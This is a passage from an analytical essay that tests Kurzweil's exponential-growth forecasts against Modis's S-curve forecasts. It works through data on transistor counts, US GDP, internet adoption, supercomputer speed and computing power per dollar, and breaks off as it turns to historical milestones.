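The distinction between a die and a package matters because dies have stopped getting bigger. A lithography machine can print only a little over 800 square millimetres at once, and NVIDIA's largest dies have been about that size since 2017. A single die can now gain transistors only if they are made smaller or placed closer together, while a package can also gain them by adding dies.

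NVIDIA's Hopper processor of 2022 had 80 billion transistors on one die. Four years later, a Rubin die has 2.1 times as many, a doubling every 3.7 years. The two-die Rubin package has 4.2 times as many as Hopper, a doubling every 1.9 years. By joining two dies, NVIDIA has kept its packages on pace with Moore's law while the individual dies have fallen behind. It plans to use four large dies in the next version, Rubin Ultra, which should arrive in late 2027, according to Lockwood's notes on the company's 2025 announcement.

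Multi-die packages already existed in 1993, when IBM's POWER2 combined eight chips with a total of 23 million transistors and Intel's Pentium had 3.1 million. Comparing a 2026 package with a 2005 die therefore exaggerates the growth somewhat. The per-die figures are the better test of Modis's forecast, which concerned how far manufacturers could shrink a circuit, though the package figures are closer to what a buyer gets.

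The Cerebras processor could count as one chip or as 84. It is a single piece of silicon, but the manufacturer prints it as a grid of 84 fields and connects them. Each field has about 48 billion transistors, 80 times the 2005 level, and the whole processor has 6,800 times that level.

Memory also makes the two counts hard to compare. Poulson has 54 megabytes of memory on its die, which at the usual six transistors per bit accounts for more than 80% of its 3.1 billion transistors. Most of Rubin's memory is on separate dies in the same package, and Wccftech reports that these dies contain another 2.5 trillion transistors. Including them would bring the package to about 900 times Poulson's count.

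### Signs of slowing

The transistor count of NVIDIA's largest die grew 23-fold in the seven years from 2005 to 2012. The next 24-fold increase took fourteen years. Part of the earlier growth came from making dies larger, which is no longer possible, but growth in density has slowed as well. Apple's phone processors went from 26 million transistors per square millimetre in 2016 to 134 million in 2020, doubling every 1.7 years. By 2023 they had reached 183 million, a doubling every 6.7 years.

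Cerebras processors all have the same area, which makes their transistor counts unusually easy to compare. AnandTech's *Cerebras Unveils Wafer Scale Engine Two (WSE2)* gives 1.2 trillion transistors for the first version in 2019 and 2.6 trillion for the second in 2021. The third had 4 trillion in 2024, so growth fell from 2.2-fold in two years to 1.5-fold in about two and a half. The current model, which the company describes in *The Future of AI is Wafer Scale*, still has 4 trillion. Cerebras decides when to move to a new manufacturing process, so the timing of these increases reflects business decisions as well as technical limits.

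The time between process generations, the successive methods for making smaller transistors, has also lengthened. Intel took four steps in eight years to move from its 90-nanometre process in 2004 to 22 nanometres in 2012. It reached 14 nanometres by 2015 but was still launching new desktop processors on that process in 2021. (These names no longer correspond to the size of any part of a transistor.) Brian Krzanich, while chief executive of Intel, cited Moore's 1975 revision as a precedent for the slowdown.

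Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, levelled off much earlier. Intel's *Microprocessor Quick Reference Guide* lists a top speed of 200 megahertz at the end of 1995, 1.5 gigahertz at the end of 2000 and 3.8 gigahertz in 2005. The company introduced nothing faster in the next three years. Clock speed had grown almost 10,000-fold since 1971 when it stalled in 2005, the year in which Kurzweil saw the knee approaching. Until then, smaller transistors had used proportionally less power, so a chip could run faster without getting hotter. This relationship, Dennard scaling, broke down in the mid-2000s, and designers put more processor cores on each chip instead.

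The cost of a transistor also matters, because Moore's original observation was about the number of components per chip that made each one cheapest. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years and had reached about $14 billion by 2015. If a factory processes the same number of wafers and density doubles every two years, the factory cost per transistor halves every four years. If density takes four years to double, the cost per transistor stays the same. At the 3.7-year pace of NVIDIA's recent dies, it falls only about 5% every four years. Joining dies doesn't lower the cost per transistor, since a package with twice as many dies needs twice as much silicon.

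### The research behind each doubling

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimate that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity, which they measure as the percentage growth that a given number of researchers achieves, has fallen by about 6.8% a year in semiconductors, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017). At that rate, the industry must double its research effort about every ten years to keep density growing at the same pace. If the industry had only as many researchers as in the early 1970s, at today's productivity, density would double about every 36 years instead of every two.

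Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an earlier version of the paper, objects to treating exponential growth as the normal case. After 25 doublings, chips are about 32 million times as dense as they were in the early 1970s. The next doubling adds as much density as all the previous ones together, so it would be odd if it took no more people than the first. This is a reasonable objection to the word "harder". But Moore's law and Kurzweil's thesis are both about percentage growth, and the same percentage gain now takes more people than it used to.

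Kurzweil attributes accelerating growth to better tools and rising investment. Investment in chip making has risen, but the work has become harder despite better tools. Exponential growth that depends on ever more researchers can continue only as long as companies can hire and pay them.

### Which forecasts failed

Modis's 2012 forecast of less than 8-fold growth clearly failed. The transistor count of the largest dies has grown 54-fold from Poulson, or 24-fold among NVIDIA's dies alone. His 2006 limit of 32-fold failed by an even wider margin. Growth in single dies since 2005 also exceeded his general bound of 100 by a factor of nearly three, though the bound would just about hold if measured from mid-2006.

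He was right that the growth would slow, and the slowdown in density looks like the later part of a logistic, but a ceiling calculated from it would be unreliable. The growth rate of NVIDIA's largest die has halved since 2012, which on a simple logistic would put it near the midpoint, with about one doubling left. The same calculation based on Moore's 1975 revision would have given a ceiling of about 136,000 transistors, too low by a factor of more than a million.

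The slowdown doesn't refute Kurzweil either, because he expected this S-curve to end before 2020. It has lasted longer than that, since manufacturers are still making transistors smaller in 2026. His thesis requires a new paradigm to take over as the old one runs out. Multi-die packages have kept transistor counts rising, but by using more silicon, and their transistors still come from the old paradigm.

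## Economic output and internet users

Modis also named trends that he thought were already levelling off, including US economic output and the number of internet users, both of which Kurzweil had charted. More than a decade of new data now shows how well Modis judged their ceilings.

### Two ways to judge a fit

Kurzweil presents the growth of real US GDP, the value of everything the country produces after adjusting for inflation, as exponential. He prints r² next to his exponential fits. This number, between 0 and 1, measures how closely two sets of figures rise and fall together. Modis objects that a high r² doesn't make one curve a good description of another, because an almost vertical straight line and an almost horizontal one have an r² of exactly 1.

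This example is a little unfair, because a program that fits a trend line to steep data would never choose the flat line. But r² is also a weak test because it is close to 1 for almost any series that rises for a long time. Fitting an exponential to a perfect logistic between 3% and 50% of its ceiling, by drawing the best straight line through the logarithms, gives an r² of about 0.99, even though the logistic's percentage growth rate nearly halves over that range.

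Modis prefers to measure fit with chi-square. He divides the gap between each data point and the curve by that point's uncertainty, squares the result and adds up the squares. A lower total means a better fit. For US GDP he got 1,112 with a logistic and 3,250 with an exponential, so the logistic fitted about three times better by this measure.

An exponential is the limiting case of a logistic with an infinitely distant ceiling, so a logistic fit with an adjustable ceiling will always do at least as well. The chi-square totals are also high in absolute terms. With the right curve and realistic uncertainties, chi-square should be roughly one per data point, and the official annual series had only about 80 points by then. Either Modis assumed uncertainties that were too small, or neither curve describes the economy well. *Real Gross Domestic Product* (U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2025)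 shows output falling by 26% between 1929 and 1933 and rising by 77% between 1940 and 1944, changes that a smooth curve would fit poorly.

The comparison shows that percentage growth had declined, but any curve with declining percentage growth would have fit the data better than the exponential, whether or not it had a ceiling.

### US output since 2013

Modis concluded that GDP had almost reached the midpoint of its S-curve and that its rate of growth would progressively slow from 2013 onward. This rate must be the amount added each year, which starts to fall at the midpoint of a logistic curve, because percentage growth falls from the start.

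The table gives both measures. The figures up to 2013 come from the bureau's annual series. The last row uses its output index, *Real gross domestic product (chain-type quantity index)* (2026), converted into 2017 dollars.

| Period | Average yearly addition ($ billion, 2017 prices) | Average yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1953–63 | 108 | 3.2% |
| 1963–73 | 213 | 4.4% |
| 1973–83 | 154 | 2.3% |
| 1983–93 | 304 | 3.4% |
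| 1993–2003 | 419 | 3.4% |
| 2003–13 | 293 | 1.8% |
| 2013–25 | 503 | 2.5% |

Yearly additions to output have been larger since 2013 than in any earlier period in the table, and they haven't started to fall. In the bureau's quarterly series, *Real Gross Domestic Product (GDPC1)* (2026), output over the four quarters to September 2026 averaged about $530 billion more than a year earlier.

Percentage growth hasn't progressively slowed either. It averaged 2.5% after 2013, which was higher than in the decade before, although that decade included a deep recession. A fairer comparison is with 2000 to 2007, when growth also averaged 2.5%.

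Modis was right that US output growth has slowed over the longer term. Output grew by 3.6% a year between 1950 and 2000 but by only 2.1% a year between 2000 and 2025. At the earlier pace, output in 2025 would have been $33.8 trillion in 2017 prices. It was $23.9 trillion, 29% less, so a single exponential describes the US economy poorly. But Modis was wrong to infer a midpoint from the slowdown.

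Modis doesn't state the ceiling, but a midpoint in 2013 implies a ceiling of twice that year's level. A logistic that passes through the actual figures for 1950 and 2013 has a ceiling of about $36 trillion, and its yearly additions peak at about $370 billion. Modis's curve may have run somewhat higher, because output in 2013 was still depressed. Making the curve 10% higher in 2013 raises the peak addition to about $420 billion, still well below the actual average of $503 billion.

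The level of GDP is much less informative than the additions to it. In 2025 the level was 8% above the first of these curves and 3% below the second, so a chart of the level would still seem to support Modis.

The recession probably explains the timing of Modis's forecast. Average additions were 30% lower in the decade to 2013 than in the decade to 2003, and fitting a curve can't show whether a drop is temporary or the start of a permanent decline. The United States was a doubtful candidate for an S-curve anyway by his own criteria.

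### Internet users

For internet use, Modis relied on an article he published in 2005. He put the ceiling in the United States at 72% of the population and thought the country had already reached it. He expected the share in the European Union to stay close to the then-current 67%, and the share in the rest of the world to rise from 18% to a ceiling of 33% in ten years. He thought the difference between America and Europe might partly reflect ways of life, since Europeans also own fewer cars per person and never went to the moon.

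The starting figures are probably from a few years after 2005. According to ABC Color's *La tasa de personas conectadas a internet en el mundo* (2026), only 15% of the world's population, including America and Europe, was online in 2005. In any case, the ten years were over by about 2020.

All three ceilings were too low. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that tracks internet use, estimates that 6.3 billion people are online in 2026, or 76% of the world's population. IT-Online's *Despite 6,3bn people online, digital divides persist* (2026) gives the share in high-income countries as 93%. Even if all of the about 800 million people in the United States and the European Union were online, the share in the rest of the world would be 73%, more than twice the forecast ceiling.

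Only the poorest countries still have internet use below 33%. ITU puts the figure at 32% for low-income countries, and its *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025) gives 36% for Africa.

Modis expected the rest of the world to rise above 33% eventually. He wrote that China, India and Africa would add many more users, but first needed infrastructure, education and higher living standards. Since the internet had grown rapidly for a decade, he expected a decade of low growth before the next S-curve. No such pause occurred. The world's share rose from 15% in 2005 to 25% in 2009, or 2.5 percentage points a year, and continued at that rate for ten years to reach 50%. Since 2019 it has risen by 3.7 points a year.

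A share of the population has an obvious upper limit, which a forecaster can use instead of estimating a ceiling from the data. ITU counts 95% as universal use because some people may never want to connect. World internet use is at 80% of that level, so Modis was right that the number of users follows some kind of S-curve. The number of users can now grow by a factor of 1.3 at most, unless the population grows too.

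### Two ceilings, one set of data

Both forecasts depended on estimating a ceiling from incomplete data, which is hard to do early in a logistic curve. At 10% of the ceiling, the curve's percentage growth rate has fallen by only a tenth from its initial value, and a slightly slower curve with a much higher ceiling can look nearly the same up to that point.

Suppose a quantity follows a logistic curve that starts at 1, doubles every two years at first, and has a ceiling of 100. After seven years it reaches 10.3, about a tenth of its ceiling. For a second logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 to pass through the same two points, the initial growth rate only has to change from about 41% a year to about 40%.

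| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.98 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 3.88 | 3.79 |
| 6 | 7.48 | 7.37 |
| 7 | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| 10 | 24.4 | 27.4 |
| 14 | 56 | 97 |
| 20 | 91 | 443 |
| 30 | 99.7 | 957 |

During the first seven years, the two curves never differ by more than 2.5%. Growth in the seventh year is 37% on one and 39% on the other. If each data point is uncertain by 10%, growth from one year to the next is uncertain by about 19 percentage points, so nobody could detect the difference between these growth rates. But by year 20, one curve's forecast is almost five times the other's.

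The curves become distinguishable around the lower one's midpoint, in year 13. If we readjust the higher curve to match the lower one at the start and at that midpoint, it still differs from the lower one by up to 29% in between. A gap that large would usually be visible in data with 10% errors.

The first seven years of this example end about where Modis places the knee, so someone at that point can't check his rule by fitting a curve to the trend. Kurzweil can't rule out a ceiling this way either, because a trend that has fitted an exponential well so far may level off at only ten times its present level.

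Three exact values are enough to determine a logistic, so perfect data would solve the problem, but only if the process is exactly logistic. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a quantity whose percentage growth rate is constant until the quantity reaches half its ceiling, after which the rate falls in a straight line to zero. Below the halfway point, such curves are pure exponentials whatever their ceilings, so even an infinite number of error-free measurements there couldn't distinguish one ceiling from another.

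They also discuss populations made up of groups that behave differently, in which the behavior of early adopters may be no guide to that of the later majority. This fits the internet case well, because Modis's "rest of the world" combined countries such as Japan and South Korea, where use was already near its maximum, with China, India and Africa, where it had hardly begun. A curve fitted to the total can flatten as growth in the first group ends, long before the second group has adopted the internet.

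### How much of the curve a fit needs

Modis had studied the uncertainty of fitted ceilings long before he reviewed Kurzweil's book. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), which he wrote with Alain Debecker, describes some 35,000 fits to simulated data. They varied the size of the errors and the portion of the curve that the data covered, and recorded how far the fitted ceiling, steepness and midpoint could be off. Modis's 2007 rule of thumb comes from this study. It says that when data cover half the curve, with errors of 10%, the ceiling is uncertain by 20%. The study gives the confidence level as 90%, but Modis later wrote 95%. The uncertainty is much larger with data from only the beginning of a curve, as it was for his two-thousand-year population fit.

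One of Modis's own forecasts shows that the method can work. Using data up to 1988, he predicted that AIDS would level off at 2.3% of all US deaths in the late 1990s, while other forecasts ranged from pessimistic to catastrophic. The share followed his curve until 1995, then declined as treatment improved. But when Modis returned to the data ten years later, he found that some values had changed by up to 80%, so the data were less reliable than the fit suggests.

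The rule of thumb is hard to apply to a process that is still growing, because checking whether the data cover half the curve requires knowing the ceiling, which the fit is supposed to find. GDP seemed to meet the condition in 2012 because the fitted curve itself had its midpoint at 2013.

Sandberg and colleagues found that fits regularly put the midpoint too early in this way. They simulated an epidemic and fitted a new logistic each time more cases came in. Until the epidemic reached its true midpoint, the fitted midpoint stayed close to the date of the forecast. They report that real forecasts from S-curves typically have the same error. One paper from July 2020 predicted a worldwide total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections, and by September 2021 the count was at least ten times as high.

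Epidemics make good tests because they end within months. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of the 2015 and 2016 Zika outbreaks in Brazil, found that estimates of the final number of cases stabilized only once the data extended slightly past the turning point. This agrees with the requirement that the data cover half the curve.

Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, tried to forecast the peak of the first COVID-19 wave in Spain. They used a standard epidemic model, in which people pass from susceptible to infected to recovered, and added a group confined at home. The model fitted the official counts up to 29 March very well, but its forecasts ranged from a flattening curve to continued exponential growth. They estimated only a 26% chance that the lockdown would produce a peak, but one came around 18 April.

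The Spanish government had tightened the lockdown on 30 March, which may have changed the outcome, so the low probability wasn't necessarily wrong. But when Castro and colleagues repeated the exercise with simulated data that contained no errors, the range of possible futures was still wide, and adding more data didn't always narrow it.

Their model also shows that slowing growth needn't lead to a ceiling soon. A lockdown slows the spread of infections even if it is too weak to stop the epidemic. In that case, growth slows for a while and then settles into a second exponential with a lower rate. US output looks more like this than like a logistic curve past its midpoint. Its growth rate fell after 2000, but has stayed close to 2.5% a year outside the recession and the slow recovery that followed.

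## Supercomputers and computing power per dollar

Transistor counts cover only one of Kurzweil's paradigms, and he expects new ones to sustain exponential growth in computing as a whole. Modis answers that a series of S-curves also has a ceiling. Two long records bear on this disagreement, one of the speed of the fastest supercomputers and the other of how much computing a fixed sum of money buys.

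### Five paradigms and a missing sixth

In 2001 Kurzweil plotted speed per $1,000, adjusted for inflation, for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. He divided them into five paradigms: the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, then machines built from relays (electrically operated switches), vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits.

In *One Half an Argument*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, Kurzweil explains that new computing methods arrive because the pressure to find them increases as the old ones near their limits. Engineers couldn't keep shrinking vacuum tubes and still maintain the vacuum, so they switched to transistors, a different technology. Lanier had asked whether Kurzweil was choosing points that fitted his curve. Kurzweil replied that including more machines only makes the trend clearer, and that no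 device from 1901 could compete on price with one from 2001. The price claim is surely true, but the dispute is about the shape of the curve and how long it will last, not whether computing got cheaper.

Kurzweil expected flat integrated circuits to reach their limit by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to become the sixth paradigm. In 2026, integrated circuits are still the dominant computing technology after about sixty years, longer than any earlier paradigm lasted. This fits poorly with his claim that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade.

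*Moore's Law over 125 years* (2023), an investor's update of Kurzweil's chart, shows the lead passing from general-purpose processors to graphics processors (GPUs) and then to chips designed for neural networks. These are all integrated circuits, so the sixth paradigm is late unless a new chip design counts as a new paradigm. If it does, the claim predicts very little, because there will always be another new design.

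### The envelope curve

In 1994 Modis published a construction that fills one large logistic curve with smaller ones, each beginning where the previous one ended. These steps are small and brief near the bottom of the large curve, become taller and longer towards the middle, and then become smaller and briefer again near the ceiling. The step at the midpoint lasts longest. A step at 80% of the ceiling lasts 41% as long as the midpoint step, and one at 97% lasts 17% as long.

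He gives two historical examples. Scientists discovered the stable chemical elements over three centuries in four regularly spaced phases, and Italy's railways spread in three waves. In both cases the successive S-curves add up to a larger one that also levels off.

Both examples have a ceiling we can explain without any curve, because there are only so many stable elements to find and a country needs only so much railway. The equivalent limit for computing would be the physical one Kurzweil uses, which is too remote to matter this century. The examples show that a cascade can have a ceiling within reach, but not whether computing has one.

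Modis uses the changing length of the steps to derive a rule for estimating saturation without knowing the ceiling. He imagines a labourer who loads computers onto trucks and notices that the names on the boxes change three times as often as they used to. The labourer could conclude that the technology behind the computers is about 87% exhausted.

Kurzweil also expects product life cycles to get shorter, because progress is accelerating. His explanation differs from Modis's in how much each step achieves. On Modis's envelope, the late steps are smaller as well as shorter, while on Kurzweil's curve each new step still multiplies performance. Deciding between them would require measuring the performance of successive computers as well as the length of their life cycles.

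Modis applied the rule to Microsoft Windows. Windows XP had gone the longest without a successor. Its replacement, Vista, lasted 57% as long, and Windows 7 would last 53% as long if Windows 8 came out in 2012. He estimated from these figures that Windows technology would be 69% to 80% exhausted by then, and he expected its growth to end by the late 2020s.

Windows 8 did come out in 2012, but the life cycles didn't keep shrinking. Microsoft released Windows 10 in July 2015 and Windows 11 in October 2021, a gap of more than six years, compared with a little over five for XP. The longest step is supposed to mark the middle of the envelope, so the middle would now be around 2018 rather than in the XP years. Growth could still end in the late 2020s, but the calculation behind that date has failed. Release dates were also weak evidence, since Microsoft decides when an update gets a new name.

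For the envelope argument to hold for computing, Modis would need to show either that each successive paradigm adds less than the one before, or that cost, energy or demand sets an independent limit. He would also need to show that the envelope isn't itself part of a larger S-curve. He describes logistic growth as fractal, with S-curves made up of smaller S-curves, so an envelope for computing that levels off could be followed by another.

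Kurzweil would need to point to a successor to the integrated circuit that has a higher ceiling and is ready in time.

### The fastest supercomputers

The TOP500 list, published twice a year since 1993, ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a large system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. In November 2005 the leader was IBM's BlueGene/L, at 280.6 trillion operations per second. In 2001 Kurzweil had repeated a projection that IBM's Blue Gene would reach a thousand trillion operations per second, or one petaflop, by 2005.

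LineShine, in Shenzhen, China, currently leads the TOP500 list. It entered the list in June at 2.198 exaflops, about 80% of its theoretical peak (TOP500, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports the same figure for the November list.

| List | Fastest machine | Speed (petaflops) | Multiple of 2005 | All 500 machines (petaflops) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
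| November 2005 | BlueGene/L | 0.281 | 1 | 2.3 |
| June 2013 | Tianhe-2 | 33.9 | 121 | 223 |
| November 2026 | LineShine | 2,198 | 7,800 | 19,570 |

If 2005 was the knee, supercomputer performance grew by Modis's factor of 100 in less than eight years. It has since reached 78 times that level.

Growth has become much slower, however. The record speed doubled about every 13 months between November 2005 and June 2013, and has doubled about every 27 months since. Growth in the combined speed of all 500 machines also slowed, from a doubling every 14 months to one every 25, so the slowdown doesn't depend on which machine ranked first.

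The combined speed of the latest list rose by only 4.4% in six months, and just 27 machines were new, the fewest in the list's history. According to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026), the list's organisers attribute this to AI companies buying up the hardware, not to slower technical progress. This is a good explanation for 2026, but the slowdown began around 2013, long before the AI boom.

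Heat is an older cause, and had already stopped clock speeds from rising. Denning (2017) describes how improvements in parallel processing, memory, networks and software kept making whole systems faster. A builder can add more processors, but the machine then costs more and uses more power. LineShine is 22% faster than El Capitan, the American machine it displaced, but draws 42% more electricity.

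The top speed on the list is no longer on course to reach the 6 × 10²³ operations per second that Modis read off Kurzweil's chart for 2045. Steady exponential growth from BlueGene/L's speed to that figure would have reached about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ by now, 11 times LineShine's speed. If the record kept growing at its pace since 2013, it would reach about 7 × 10²⁰ in 2045, about 1/800 of Modis's figure, and 6 × 10²³ in the late 2060s.

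The answer changes if AI data centres count as supercomputers. The research organisation Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the largest one, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million NVIDIA H100 chips. Each H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second on less precise 16-bit numbers, so the total is about 1.5 × 10²¹. Reaching 6 × 10²³ by 2045 would then require a doubling every 2.2 years, about the pace of the TOP500 list since 2013.

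The comparison overstates the data centre's relative speed because it compares theoretical speed at low precision with measured speed at high precision. It also illustrates why the size of the largest machine is a poor measure of technology, since a company can double a machine's speed by buying twice as many chips. Computing power per dollar, Kurzweil's preferred measure, avoids this problem.

### What $1,000 buys

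*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* forecast that around 2023, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second, Kurzweil's estimate for one human brain. In 2001 he had specified that his figures from 2000 onward count the simple calculations of neural networks, which he considered at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. The fair comparison is therefore with chips that do low-precision arithmetic.

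*Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists several such chips in a table. By its figures, $1,000 bought between 5 × 10¹³ and 1.3 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second in 2023. A commenter objected that the table leaves out the specialised units of one graphics card, the $1,600 RTX 4090. Including them raises the highest figure to about 4 × 10¹⁴. The forecast for 2023 was too high by a factor of at least 24.

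Kurzweil's 2024 figures give a similar result. They show about a twentieth of the growth his formula gives from 2005, but the curve is so steep that this puts computing only about four years behind schedule.

The gap has widened since. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* lists Google's TPU v6e as the best value, at 3.6 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar. If a calculation with 8-bit numbers counts as eight bit-operations, $1,000 buys 4.5 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second. Kurzweil's formula gives 1.1 × 10¹⁷ for 2026, over 200 times as much.

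The text of Kurzweil's 2005 book makes more cautious short-term projections than the formula in its appendix. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, which collects the book's projections with page references, gives 10¹⁷ calculations per second for $1,000 in the early 2030s and 10²⁶ by the mid-2040s. To grow that much in about fourteen years, computing power per dollar would have to double every five or six months, faster than anything in the historical record.

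Epoch AI finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. If the TPU's performance per dollar improved at that rate from 2026, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second around 2040 and 10²⁶ around 2090. If it doubled every sixteen months, the faster pace in Kurzweil's 2024 book, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second in the 2070s.

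### Tests of the double exponential

Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that computing power per dollar had doubled every three years in the first half of the twentieth century, every two years in the 1950s and early 1960s, and every year after that.

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) provides another long record. Nordhaus, a Yale economist, compared 253 devices with calculation by hand. One unit of computing power is roughly the ability to add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in eighty. Different eras need different tests, so he linked simple addition speeds to later benchmarks. To check the links, a colleague ran a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on an ordinary PC. The PC was 470 billion times as powerful as calculation by hand, close to the 410 billion in the index.

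Nordhaus found that the cost of a computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006. Progress was slow until the Second World War, at around 3% a year. It sped up sharply around 1944 and accelerated again in the mid-1980s.

The table compares measured doubling times with those in Kurzweil's formula. The first three rows use Nordhaus's growth rates, the fourth uses Kurzweil's 2024 figures and the last uses Epoch AI's.

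| Period | Measured doubling time (years) | Doubling time in Kurzweil's formula (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Before about 1940 | 23 | 3.2 |
| 1945–80 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1980–2006 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 2005–23 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 2023–26 | 1.7 | 0.9 |

The formula works well for the second half of the twentieth century, when growth was slightly faster than it requires, but badly before and after. Kurzweil's curve rises about 6,000-fold between 1900 and 1940, while growth of 3% a year gives little more than a threefold increase. Nordhaus warns that his estimates before 1945 are subject to large errors and that published figures for the early machines can differ by a factor of three, but a difference of that size is far too small to close the gap.

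After 2005 the doubling time stopped shrinking and began to lengthen. Kurzweil takes the best machine available, Epoch AI averages over all the AI chips sold, and Nordhaus includes running costs, so the difference between 1.3 and 1.7 years may mean little. But Epoch AI also gets the longer figure when it compares individual products. It calculates that NVIDIA's GB300, launched in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016, which is a doubling every 1.7 years.

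Part of even this growth came from using shorter numbers. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, finds that the performance of AI hardware grew by 36% a year at a fixed precision of 16 bits. Number formats designed for machine learning provided additional gains. Those gains will run out, because designers can go from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4, but they can't keep halving the length of a number.

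Kurzweil's own description has changed too. In 2001 he stressed that his 49 machines curved upward on a logarithmic chart. In his 2024 book he introduces the corresponding chart, which covers 1939 to 2023, as a roughly straight line.

The most careful statistical test supports part of the earlier claim. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, studied six measures: data storage, bandwidth and calculating speed, and what each of them costs. They kept only record-setting technologies and fitted the curve

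y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

Here α and β set the level and pace, and λ sets the shape. The curve becomes an ordinary exponential as λ approaches zero, and growth is hyperbolic if λ is negative. The estimate of λ was negative and statistically significant in all six series, so Nagy and colleagues rejected the plain exponential.

They could not say what should replace it. They also fitted a double exponential and a broken exponential, which is two ordinary exponentials joined at a break, and scored each curve on its fit, with a penalty for extra parameters. The broken exponential beat the hyperbolic curve in five of the six series, and the double exponential lost to it in four. These differences were too small to choose a winner. The curves' forecasts still differ enormously, because a broken exponential may have accelerated only once, while a double exponential never stops accelerating.

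The test's data come from a collection published in 2006, so they end at about the time of Kurzweil's supposed knee and miss the later slowdown. The test also can't show whether Modis is right, because none of the four curves has a ceiling.

Together, these series show that growth was faster than exponential until about the end of the twentieth century and has been roughly exponential since, at a lower rate. The 2023 LessWrong post argues that this slowdown is temporary because the doubling times of two to three years that other analysts report reflect only the GPU's S-curve, and a new paradigm will restore the older trend. The post estimates that computing would become about 1,000 times cheaper by 2030 on the double exponential and about 10 times cheaper on an ordinary one. At a constant rate, a 1,000-fold gain in seven years would require a 19-fold gain in the first three. At Epoch AI's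 rate, the gain was 3.3-fold, slightly more than the ordinary exponential requires.

Recent spending also gives a rough test of Kurzweil's equations, in which more spending on computing raises the growth rate. ITPro cites an Epoch AI estimate that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If each dollar buys 49% more computing power each year, spending on these chips is growing by about 68% a year. Under Kurzweil's equations, the improvement per dollar should have accelerated dramatically, but it is no faster than the average since 2016. The test covers only three years, and AI chips are only part of all computing, but they are the part where spending has grown most.

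### A ratio of two S-curves

Modis attributed the double exponential to dividing one logistic curve, processor performance, by another, price. He added that such a ratio can also grow more slowly than an exponential, so a forecaster should estimate the two curves separately before dividing them.

The growth rate of the ratio shows what his explanation implies. Let performance follow a logistic with steepness a and penetration p, and let price follow a falling logistic with steepness b. If q is the share of the price fall already completed, performance per dollar grows at the rate

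a(1 − p) + bq

The rate starts at a. If the price starts to fall while performance is still far from its ceiling, the rate rises for a while, as it does on a double exponential. But it can never exceed a + b, and it declines again as performance levels off. The measured doubling times fit this pattern because they first shrink and then lengthen, whereas on a double exponential they would keep shrinking.

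The match is only rough. Nordhaus's series covers several paradigms, so a single logistic for performance probably doesn't describe it well. AI chips don't fit the price half of the explanation at all, because their price has risen. After inflation, a GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as a P100 did and performs about 200 times as well, so all of the gain in performance per dollar has come from performance.

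That also weakens a reply in the LessWrong discussion. When a commenter objected that transistors can't become smaller than atoms, the post's author answered that computing per dollar can keep improving if chips become cheaper. NVIDIA's high profit margins leave room for a price cut, but that would be a one-time gain, not a new source of exponential growth.

Slower growth could mean that computing per dollar is approaching a ceiling, as Modis expects. The record contains one earlier slowdown, in the 1970s, when Nordhaus found that progress was the slowest since the war, with a doubling about every three years. Even that was far from the lull that Modis says separates one S-curve from the next. At the rate Nordhaus gives for the years after 1980, the cost of a computation had fallen by another factor of about 17 million by 2006, so someone who in 1980 took the slowdown as a sign that little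 growth remained would have been wrong.

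## Milestones in cosmic and human history

Unlike population, oil and computing power, the pace of change has no units that anyone can count, so Modis built a measure of it from the dates of important events between the Big Bang and the internet. Kurzweil charted the same dates early in his 2005 book to argue that change is accelerating towards a Singularity, while Modis concluded from them that it was about to slow down. Both ideas are called a singularity. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings of the term, including "accelerating change" for Kurzweil and "inflexion point" for Modis.

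### From 302 dates to 28 milestones

In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) describes starting with 20 milestones from a brainstorming session. A logistic curve fitted them, but critics suspected bias in the choice of events, so he collected timelines by other people. His final set had thirteen timelines, including one of his own, and 302 dates. The astronomer Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar" supplied 47 of the dates, and others came from the American Museum of Natural History, Encyclopaedia Britannica and the Nobel Prize-winning biochemist Paul Boyer.

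Modis sorted the dates into bins that get wider further back in time, and set their boundaries so that each bin contained one cluster of events. Each cluster became one of 28 "canonical" milestones, dated at the cluster's peak. The first is the Big Bang, the fifteenth is the domestication of fire, and the last, dated 1995, is the internet together with the sequencing of the human genome.

To turn dates into amounts of change, Modis reasoned that a milestone is more important if it changes more, and also if more time passes before the next one:

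importance = change × time to the next milestone

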